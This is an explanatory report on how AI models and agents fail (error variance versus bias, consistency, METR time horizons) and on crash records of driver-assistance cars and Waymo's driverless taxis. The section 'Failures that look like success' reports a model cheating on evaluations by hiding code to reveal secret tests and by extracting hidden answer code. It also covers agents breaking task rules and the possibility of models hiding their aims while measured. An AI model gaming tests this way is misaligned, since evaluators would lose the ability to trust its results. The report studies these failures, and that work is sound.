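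Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on half its attempts and 0.1 on the rest. Its average answer is 50:50, and its total error is 1.20, of which variance accounts for 0.51, or 42 per cent. The rest is bias, so under this formula even a model whose answers vary widely has some bias if its average answer does not match the correct one. A model that gives the correct option 0.1 every time has a total error of 2.30, all of it bias.

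The clearest result is that variance made up more of the models' error on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. This could simply be because harder questions produce more erratic mistakes, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The attempts with more reasoning were clearly more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate.

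The reasoning lengths in that comparison were not assigned, so long reasoning may be a symptom of a failing attempt rather than its cause. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, the models performed better, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Companies should therefore not expect to make an agent steadier by cutting its thinking time, but an unusually long run may be a reason to check the result.

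Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. They became more erratic on the hardest questions, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. Bias fell at similar rates at every difficulty level, while variance fell more slowly on hard questions. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

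They also trained small models of increasing size to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The task has a single known goal, which makes the test clean, but it is very different from the work of an agent with access to a company's email account.

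Averaging answers reduced erratic errors, as the theory predicts. With up to 32 answers from o4-mini for each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. For the cart that stops at 94 or 102 cm, averaging four estimates would cut the total error from 20 to 8. For the cart that stops at 75 or 85 cm, it would cut the error only from 425 to about 406. Hägele and colleagues add that an agent acting in the world can seldom use this remedy, because actions such as sending a payment cannot be repeated and averaged.

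### Objections to the "hot mess" conclusion

Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. A forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, criticizes this conclusion on several grounds.

One objection is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the errors are. In the table, variance makes up a far larger share of the error for the cart that stops at 94 or 102 cm than for the one that stops at 75 or 85 cm, even though the first cart has less variance and much less bias. The critic points out that a model with tiny errors could score as highly incoherent and still work effectively against people's interests. A commenter adds that a good player of some games randomises on purpose, and the measure would count this skill as noise.

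The critic also disputes the trend with model size. In the tests with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, error-incoherence fell as the models grew in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The critic accepts that error-incoherence increases with task length.

The most important objection is that the bias in these experiments reflects a lack of ability rather than a different goal. A small model has a large bias because it cannot imitate the search program well, so the fall in bias with size shows growing ability and is little evidence about goals. The critic also argues that the experiments leave out a model that hides its aims, which would look friendly while it was being measured.

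In a reply, the paper's team conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. They also accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, which is whether a model's errors agree across separate attempts. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, defended its method. He expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments do. He is right that measurements are needed, but a trend predicts well only if researchers measure the quantity in question. These experiments give good evidence that long tasks produce erratic failures in today's models, but only weak evidence about the goals of future ones.

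Hägele and colleagues note a related limit. They divide bias into two gaps, the first between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the second between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, because each had a well-defined right answer. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, this gap would become the main source of error as models become more capable and the other errors shrink.

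### Wrong answers in place of no answer

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that errors changed in kind, in a way that directly affects supervisors. The study compared models within several families on whether their mistakes matched what people find difficult, how often they avoided answering, and how much the wording of a question mattered.

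Questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. However, making the models larger and training them further to follow instructions did not produce a range of easy questions where users could rely on them completely. The other main result, according to Kaltenbrunner, an outside researcher who assessed the work for Science Media Centre Spain, was that the larger models tended to give plausible wrong answers where others would have avoided the question.

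In a hypothetical example, a small model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, declines 30 and gets 20 wrong. A larger one answers 70 correctly, declines 5 and gets 25 wrong. The larger model is better by the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly, and is slightly more accurate on the questions it answers. But a user of the small model knows at once about 30 of its 50 failures, while a user of the larger one knows at once about only 5 of 30, because the other 25 look like answers.

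Schellaert, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, concluded that user supervision would not solve the problem because people trust the models too much and fail to recognise wrong results. This fits the life-support experiment, in which students accepted wrong diagnoses from an aid that seemed to be working.

The models in the *Nature* study are now several generations old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same faults in o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but they call these examples anecdotal, and those models are old too. For current models, it is more useful to ask whether users can tell from a model's expressed confidence when to check its answers.

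### Success, consistency and predictability in agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this along with other aspects of reliability. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline, and they used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had verified. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, introduced faults in the tools and changed the data formats.

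Their measure of consistency ignores whether the agent is any good. If an agent succeeds at a task on a fraction p of its attempts, the task scores:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that attempts a task five times scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Suppose two agents both succeed on 60 per cent of attempts. The first always solves the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, so its consistency is 1. The second solves every task three times out of five, so its consistency is 0.04. An office could give the first agent those six tasks and do the other four by hand, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

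Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of model releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones from the same provider. The agents usually chose similar actions on each attempt but carried them out in a different order.

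The consistency formula may explain some of this. A model that fails a task every time scores 1 for consistency, while a better model that solves it in two of five attempts scores 0.04. Progress on a difficult task can therefore look like a loss of reliability. But this explanation is incomplete, because the formula alone would make tasks of medium difficulty the least consistent, and Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty.

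Other aspects improved more. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. In recent models, especially Claude models, the ratings matched the success rates better, so that tasks rated at 80 per cent succeeded closer to 80 per cent of the time. This is more encouraging than the *Nature* study's findings. However, an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and rates every task at 80 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a supervisor choose which tasks to check. Rabanser and colleagues separately measured how well the ratings distinguished successes from failures. This generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones.

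Agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Recent models broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues list as limitations that a language model judged the violations and that they used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each.

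Developers now publish some consistency figures themselves. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test of financial and spreadsheet analysis correctly on all five attempts. This is more informative than a score from one attempt, but it should be reported with the average success rate, which could be anywhere from 62.5 per cent, if the model always failed the other questions, to 92.5 per cent, if it failed each of them only once.

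### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR times human experts on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success against the human time. It reads both the 50 and 80 per cent horizons off this curve. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended.

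On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The 50 per cent horizon was a record at the time, but the 80 per cent horizon was about the same as for older models. The upper limit of METR's estimate for the 50 per cent horizon was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of long tasks.

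The distance between the two horizons shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, these two points imply a 90 per cent horizon of about 7 minutes. The figure of almost five hours is of little use for a payment agent that has to be right nearly every time. Extending the curve to 99 per cent would give a few seconds, but that result would reflect the assumed shape of the curve more than the model's abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on any that were faulty.

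METR also reports that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates across models, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. This conflicts somewhat with the flat reliability scores from Rabanser and colleagues, but both can be right, because the 80 per cent horizon can lengthen while an agent stays just as erratic on tasks at the edge of its ability.

Agents also fail some tasks consistently. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third and varied on the rest. If it solved the variable tasks half the time, its overall success rate was about 50%, and two-thirds of its failures came from tasks it never solved. Variance in an agent's results is therefore only part of the problem. The consistent failures may be due to missing skills rather than anything worse.

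Newer models have exceeded the range in which this measure is reliable. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. In January, METR (2026) had re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values lay within the earlier margins of error. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

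A horizon also applies only to the work METR tested, which is mostly software. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet making coffee in the real world. A software agent and an embodied system built on the same model can therefore have very different failure rates.

AI agents seem to do worse on work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. By type of work, success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing certain kinds of code. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 had already reached about 50 per cent at just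 over two hours in August 2025. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete internally with 80 per cent success has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The comparison is loose because OpenAI estimates the length of its own tasks and chooses which ones to give its agents, but a failure rate from real work is still a better starting point for a risk profile.

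### Failures that look like success

Error scores work only if the scorer can identify a correct result, and models that can find faults in the scoring can get a good score without doing the task. In its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

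METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR said the model's time horizon depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated these attempts. The horizon is longer if they count as successes than if they count as failures. An error-incoherence score would have the same problem. Hägele and colleagues scored software repairs by the tests the code passed, so a repair that passed the tests by cheating would have counted as having no error.

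This is the best evidence here that capable systems may pursue a wrong goal competently. A weaker model could not have extracted the answers, even if its training had pushed it in the same direction. But this evidence doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol has a lasting aim beyond passing the test. METR also believes that the prompts in its test software can influence how often models cheat, so the rate reflects both the model and its setting.

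*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, includes alignment among eleven kinds of work. The best model succeeds on 12 per cent of the benchmark. In its cybersecurity trials for alignment, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cases, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report. This failure is very consistent, but it could come from a model putting the goal above the rules, or from rules so numerous that some slip is almost certain. The overall count cannot separate these explanations.

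The number of violations fell in Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tasks, which suggests the opposite. But an agent gains little by breaking a rule in most of those tasks, whereas a hard test with a flaw in its scoring rewards an agent for finding the flaw, so better behaviour in one setting may not carry over to the other.

Many evaluations don't address this question. For Anthropic's system card on the capabilities and safety of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) independently assessed whether the model would speed up AI research, but did not attempt to assess its alignment. Rabanser and colleagues also exclude alignment, and warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

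### Consequences for a risk profile

A commenter on the critical forum post contrasted two predictions about how models fail in new situations. If a model's abilities carry over better than its intended goal, it will skillfully pursue the wrong goal, so its failures should be consistent. The commenter cites a game-playing agent that had learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. If the model's abilities fail first, it will get confused, and its failures should look more random. Repeating a task many times is therefore a useful test, but it isn't enough, because missing skills also cause consistent failure.

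Changing the task can distinguish these explanations, much as *Colosseum V2* changes a robot arm's instructions to see whether the arm uses them. If a coding agent cheats when it can reach the hidden tests but does the work properly when it cannot, lack of skill does not explain the cheating.

When a system fails erratically, repeated trials give a fair estimate of how often it will fail, provided the trials resemble its use. A check as simple as a majority vote can reduce these errors. If an agent gives a wrong answer on 10 per cent of attempts, independently each time, the majority of three attempts will be wrong on at most 2.8 per cent of tasks. Long tasks also need checkpoints. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may be a good assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

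Voting among copies of a model does not correct a wrong goal that all the copies share. Testing may also show no failures until the situation that triggers the behaviour arises. The measures that help are checking the outcome in a way the model cannot influence, limiting what the model can reach, and correcting whatever its training rewarded.

Random errors and systematic errors also differ in when they cause harm. Suppose 1,000 learned carts each make ten trips a day. If each trip has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, the fleet has about one collision a day, in different places, and its owner soon knows the rate. If the carts have instead learned to save time by cutting corners whenever an aisle looks empty, they might run for months without a collision. If the warehouse then puts up tall shelves that hide people from the cameras, all the carts start risking collisions on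 the same day.

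## Crash records of driver-assistance and driverless cars

Driving is the best-documented example of a task done at several levels of autonomy, because unassisted drivers, drivers with Level 2 assistance and driverless Level 4 cars all use public roads.

Most US records on automated cars exist because of the Standing General Order, a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes in which a system at Level 2 or above was running within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and order recalls, so companies do not have to report how far their cars drive, and researchers have to get mileage from other sources.

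### Driver assistance in Nissan and BMW cars

Cars with a Level 2 system usually also have emergency systems, such as automatic emergency braking, which act only when a crash is about to happen. Researchers therefore have to separate the added effect of the continuous assistance from the effect of the emergency systems.

*Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019), a study of US insurance claims by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compared 2017 and 2018 Nissan Rogues with and without ProPILOT, Nissan's Level 2 system. After allowing for the cars' other features, those with ProPILOT had 12 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 28 to 43 per cent fewer injury claims, depending on the type of insurance. HLDI called this early evidence that the system was preventing crashes.

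The evidence was weak because cars with ProPILOT accounted for only 2 per cent of the data, about 9,000 insured vehicle-years, and just one of the reductions was statistically significant. Claims for damage to the insured car fell by only 1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a 43 per cent fall in one kind of injury claim. When HLDI studied the Rogue again in 2021, adding the 2019 models, it found no benefit beyond that of emergency braking.

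Insurance data do not show what kind of crash led to a claim or where it happened, so thousands of car-park scrapes could hide a real benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's sister organisation, tried to remove this problem in *Convenience or safety system?*. She took police-reported crashes from 17 states for the same Nissan models and for BMWs from 2013 to 2017, and kept only those that a Level 2 system might prevent, in which the car hit the one in front or drifted out of its lane. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

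The table compares Rogues that had ProPILOT with Rogues that had only the emergency systems.

| Crash type | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car in front | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Drifting out of the lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The difference was larger on slow local roads than on motorways, so something other than ProPILOT, about the cars or their owners, probably explains much of it. If ProPILOT were preventing these crashes, the difference should be largest on motorways, because drivers seldom use such systems on slow local roads, and below 37 mph ProPILOT steers only when it is following another vehicle.

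Better headlights may be part of the explanation. Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones (IIHS, 2024). The difference in lane-departure crashes on motorways was largest in the dark. Headlights should matter less in rear-end crashes, because the car ahead has its own lights, so another part of the explanation may be that people who paid extra for ProPILOT drove more carefully.

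The BMWs had 11 per cent fewer lane-departure crashes with the Level 2 system, but the confidence interval ran from 32 per cent fewer to 17 per cent more. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that such systems prevent crashes.

Her check on slow roads has a weakness, because the odometer readings do not separate motorway miles from other miles. If ProPILOT owners did more of their driving on motorways, the study would understate the system's benefit there and overstate it on slow roads, which would match the pattern in the table.

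Usage figures also give reason to doubt that ProPILOT caused the whole difference. In a field test that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers had a Level 2 system on for an average of 8 to 20 per cent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If Nissan owners used ProPILOT about as much, and their crash risk was the same on every motorway mile, then even preventing every rear-end crash while it was on would cut the motorway rate by at most 20 per cent. Cicchino measured a 26 per cent reduction, though the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent to zero.

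The same problem with road type affects other studies of Level 2. In 2021, interstates carried 26 per cent of miles driven in the US but had 10 per cent of the crashes, so their crash rate was about 40 per cent of the average. If drivers used a system only on interstates, comparing those miles with all driving would make it seem to cut crashes by about 60 per cent even if it had no effect.

According to Cicchino, Goodall (2024) adjusted Tesla's published figures to account for motorway driving and concluded that crash rates with and without Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, were closer than the company had reported. Leslie and colleagues (2022) compared GM cars with and without the Level 2 system Super Cruise on motorways and did not report a meaningful difference in risk. HLDI had earlier found 13 per cent fewer collision claims for Teslas after a software update introduced Autopilot, but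 the update also added other features, including one to avoid side collisions.

Studies that Cicchino cites also found that drivers look away from the road more when these systems are on, as expected from the laboratory work on supervision. She did not find more crashes in cars that had the systems, but she could not tell whether they were on when a crash happened. The cars she studied were early designs, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

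### Two measurements of Waymo's driverless cars

Because a driverless car has no human driver, researchers compare its crash record with that of people driving other cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several US cities, with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that people might have reported to the police over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The human drivers covered about 222 billion miles. The study left out motorways, where driverless Waymos did not yet run.

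Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). Their rate of crashes that injured someone was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, or 4 per cent according to the IIHS press release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been about 48 per cent lower than the human rate.

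The mix of cities did not distort the total much, even though Waymo did much of its driving in Phoenix, where human crash rates were high. People driving Waymo's miles in each city at the local human crash rate would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 per cent fewer.

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, 82 per cent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. In Austin, where it has driven 21 million miles, it reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

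| Injury crashes per million miles | IIHS, 2021–2024 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless Waymos | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |

The reductions match, but Waymo's rates are more than twice those from IIHS, both for its own cars and for human drivers. Waymo counts every alleged injury. Teoh and colleagues generally left out crashes in which someone complained of pain but left the scene, because few people would report such crashes.

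Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to police, and weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, since busy areas have more crashes. For San Francisco, IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27, compared with Waymo's 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the gap must come from the choice of streets and other differences in method.

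Even if we compare Waymo's own higher figure for its cars (0.67) with the lower human figure from IIHS (1.49), the combination least favourable to Waymo, its rate is 55 per cent lower. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but there is little doubt that Waymo's rate was lower in the cities and years studied. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it had to rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that Waymo wrote.

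Neither comparison establishes how often driverless cars kill people. In the IIHS data, human drivers had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one, so the absence of deaths in Waymo's first 50 million miles is weak evidence of a lower rate. Waymo reports that it has not driven far enough to test fatal crashes separately. Its figure for serious injuries depends on obtaining police reports, and it classes cases without a report as unknown.

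The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and people in old cars. It is a fair baseline for what Waymo replaces, but a poor measure of how well an attentive person can drive. In an insurance study cited by Waymo, covering 25 million miles, its cars' property-damage claims were 86 per cent lower than those for recent models and 88 per cent lower than those for all cars. This suggests that the age of the other cars explains little of the difference, though both comparisons still include drunk drivers.

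### What counts as a crash

Until June 2025, companies running Level 4 cars had to report almost any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers normally have to report a crash without injuries only if the damage passes a threshold, such as $1,000 in California, and they fail to report many crashes above it. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that over half of US crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police.

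To make the two sides comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' reports themselves. Removing duplicates cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded cases that were off public roads, were not really crashes or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577.

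This judgement greatly affects Waymo's driverless crash rate. The table compares the rate under four ways of counting with the same human rate of 4.06.

| Crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash left after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Estimated crashes with police involvement | 83 | 1.7 | 59% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the published result) | 64 | 1.3 | 68% lower |
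| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

Waymo's reports per mile can't be compared directly with police statistics, because most of the reports describe contacts that a human driver would never have reported. The comparison would make Waymo's cars appear to crash nearly twice as often as human drivers do.

The estimate of 83 crashes is a check on the researchers' own judgement. Company reports mentioned police involvement in 68 per cent of the "yes" crashes, 42 per cent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 per cent of the "no" crashes. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. But the "no" group is so large that 16 per cent of it adds many crashes. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes. That is probably too many for a fair comparison, since police involvement does not always produce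 a crash report.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to judge the same kind of reports. The model classed 240 of 512 crashes as not worth reporting even though the company had named a police agency in another field. In nearly all of these 240, the written account did not mention the police.

A comparison can also go wrong by mixing crashes with crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

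Tows, which researchers often treat as a sign of a serious crash, can also mislead, because companies collect an automated car that cannot safely continue by itself, even if only a sensor is damaged. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Damage alone would not produce this imbalance, since the other vehicle usually hit the automated car. When Jang counted every tow as serious, reversing crashes appeared 10.3 times as common among serious driverless crashes as among serious human ones. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of the driverless reversing crashes qualified as serious.

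Empty cars have a similar effect on injuries, because there are fewer people to hurt. About half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Jang found that someone was injured in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes and in 66 per cent of comparable crashes with human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars alone, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap, although cars carrying passengers may also take different routes. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag figures show a reduction similar to that for injuries.

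An empty car has a safety benefit because nobody inside can be hurt in a crash. The risk profile should count this benefit under how badly a failure can harm people. It is not evidence of how well the car drives, and it shrinks if empty taxis add traffic.

### The crashes driverless cars have

Because mileage data are missing, Jang compared the mix of crashes. His data cover every company that reports driverless crashes, not only Waymo. Two kinds of crash made up a much smaller share of the total for driverless cars than for human drivers. The share in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on how he defined a reportable crash. The share involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

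A share can fall because other kinds of crash increase, but the rates per mile show the same pattern. Teoh and colleagues found 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile for Waymo. The result for turning is less certain, because Jang used a language model to sort the crashes by type, and the federal data offer no direct way to check its accuracy on turning crashes.

Rear-end crashes show the clearest difference. How often a type of car gets hit from behind depends mostly on how much it is on the road, so that count can substitute for the missing mileage data. Human drivers hit other vehicles from behind as often as they are hit, which gives a ratio of 1.000. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.121, or about one strike for every eight times another vehicle hit them.

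A car that brakes without warning would also have a low ratio, because other vehicles would keep running into it. The mileage data give little support for this explanation in Waymo's case. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. The estimate is imprecise, and its range just includes no difference, but there is no sign of an increase. In the same data, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often, a figure based on two crashes.

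Waymo's later figures show that better driving by the car prevents many kinds of crash but has less effect on those that depend on the driver behind. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 it would expect from human drivers, and 88 injury crashes involving rear-end impacts, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of its injury crashes.

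Some crashes come from the taxi service. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a set of NHTSA slides, describes passengers who opened a door into passing traffic. Passenger pick-ups account for about a quarter of the sideswipes in which another vehicle hit a car with no safety driver (a person in the driver's seat ready to take over), but for none of those in which the car had one. Other cars drove into hanging chains or picked up debris.

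Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), as reported by Jang, seems to contradict the good record on turning. The study compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones, matched on conditions. Automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most situations, but 5.25 times the odds at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times when turning. Both results on turning could be right, since the study mixed Level 2 cars with Level 4 ones, while Jang looked only at driverless cars and separated different kinds of turn. The dawn and dusk figure is a good reason to test cameras and other sensors in low light.

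In the IIHS study, 41 per cent of Waymo's 64 crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent for human drivers. These shares are not crash rates, because neither the Waymo data nor the human data gives miles by time of day. A taxi that works mainly in the evening would have a high share of crashes in the dark even if darkness did not affect its risk of crashing.

### Miles that nobody publishes

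Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023, did not publish comparable figures, and most current companies don't either. Teoh and colleagues judged that 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes might have warranted a police report, but without the mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

Even for Waymo, researchers sometimes have to estimate the miles driven. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 648 crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. It estimated the mileage at about 116 million, with a plausible range of 100 to 130 million, by interpolating between totals that Waymo had announced. Dividing the crashes by that range gives 5.0 to 6.5 per million miles (the paper quotes 4.8 to 6.3). An insurer setting prices from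 these figures would face an uncertainty of about 30 per cent from the mileage estimate alone.

Trends calculated from estimated miles are especially unreliable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) calculates that reported incidents fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while miles grew about 3.3 times, so total reported incidents almost doubled. Part of the fall in the rate may come from a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA raised the reporting threshold and some minor contacts no longer counted. The size of this effect can't be determined from the published totals.

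### Comparing the levels

Level 2 and Level 4 cars crash in different places. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) grouped 2,380 NHTSA crash records up to July 2024 by similarity. Three of the four groups consisted mainly of Level 2 cars, mostly Teslas on fast roads. The fourth consisted mainly of Level 4 cars. The average speed limit in that group was 28 mph, and almost half the crashes happened at intersections.

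Driverless taxis spend most of their time on city streets and would have most of their crashes there even if they drove perfectly, so the data do not support Palit and colleagues' inference that Level 4 cars still struggle in mixed traffic. Jang's rear-end figures suggest that many of the 40 per cent of Level 4 cars that had stopped before the crash were waiting, for example at a red light, when someone hit them. Palit and colleagues suggest instead that these cars may have had trouble recognising their surroundings.

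Companies had to report minor contacts for Level 4 cars but only more serious crashes for Level 2 cars, so it is unsurprising that airbags opened in a larger share of the Level 2 crashes that Palit and colleagues examined. Tesla files so many reports partly because its cars send it crash data automatically, whereas a manufacturer that learns of crashes only from customers will miss some.

These crash records do not show risk rising steadily with autonomy. Level 2 cars crash about as often as similar cars without the system, as far as studies have been able to measure. Waymo, the Level 4 fleet with published miles, crashes much less often than human drivers. If autonomy by itself made driving more dangerous, Waymo should have done worse than the assisted cars. The results fit better with the idea that partial automation carries its own risk because it still depends on a person who has little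 to do, but the crash counts in the Level 2 studies do not show that risk either.

The two results cannot be compared directly. Cicchino compared Nissans with other Nissans that already had emergency braking, which cut their rear-end crashes by about half. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with everyone on the road, including people whose cars had no emergency braking. A much simpler system might therefore also provide some of Waymo's 68 per cent benefit.

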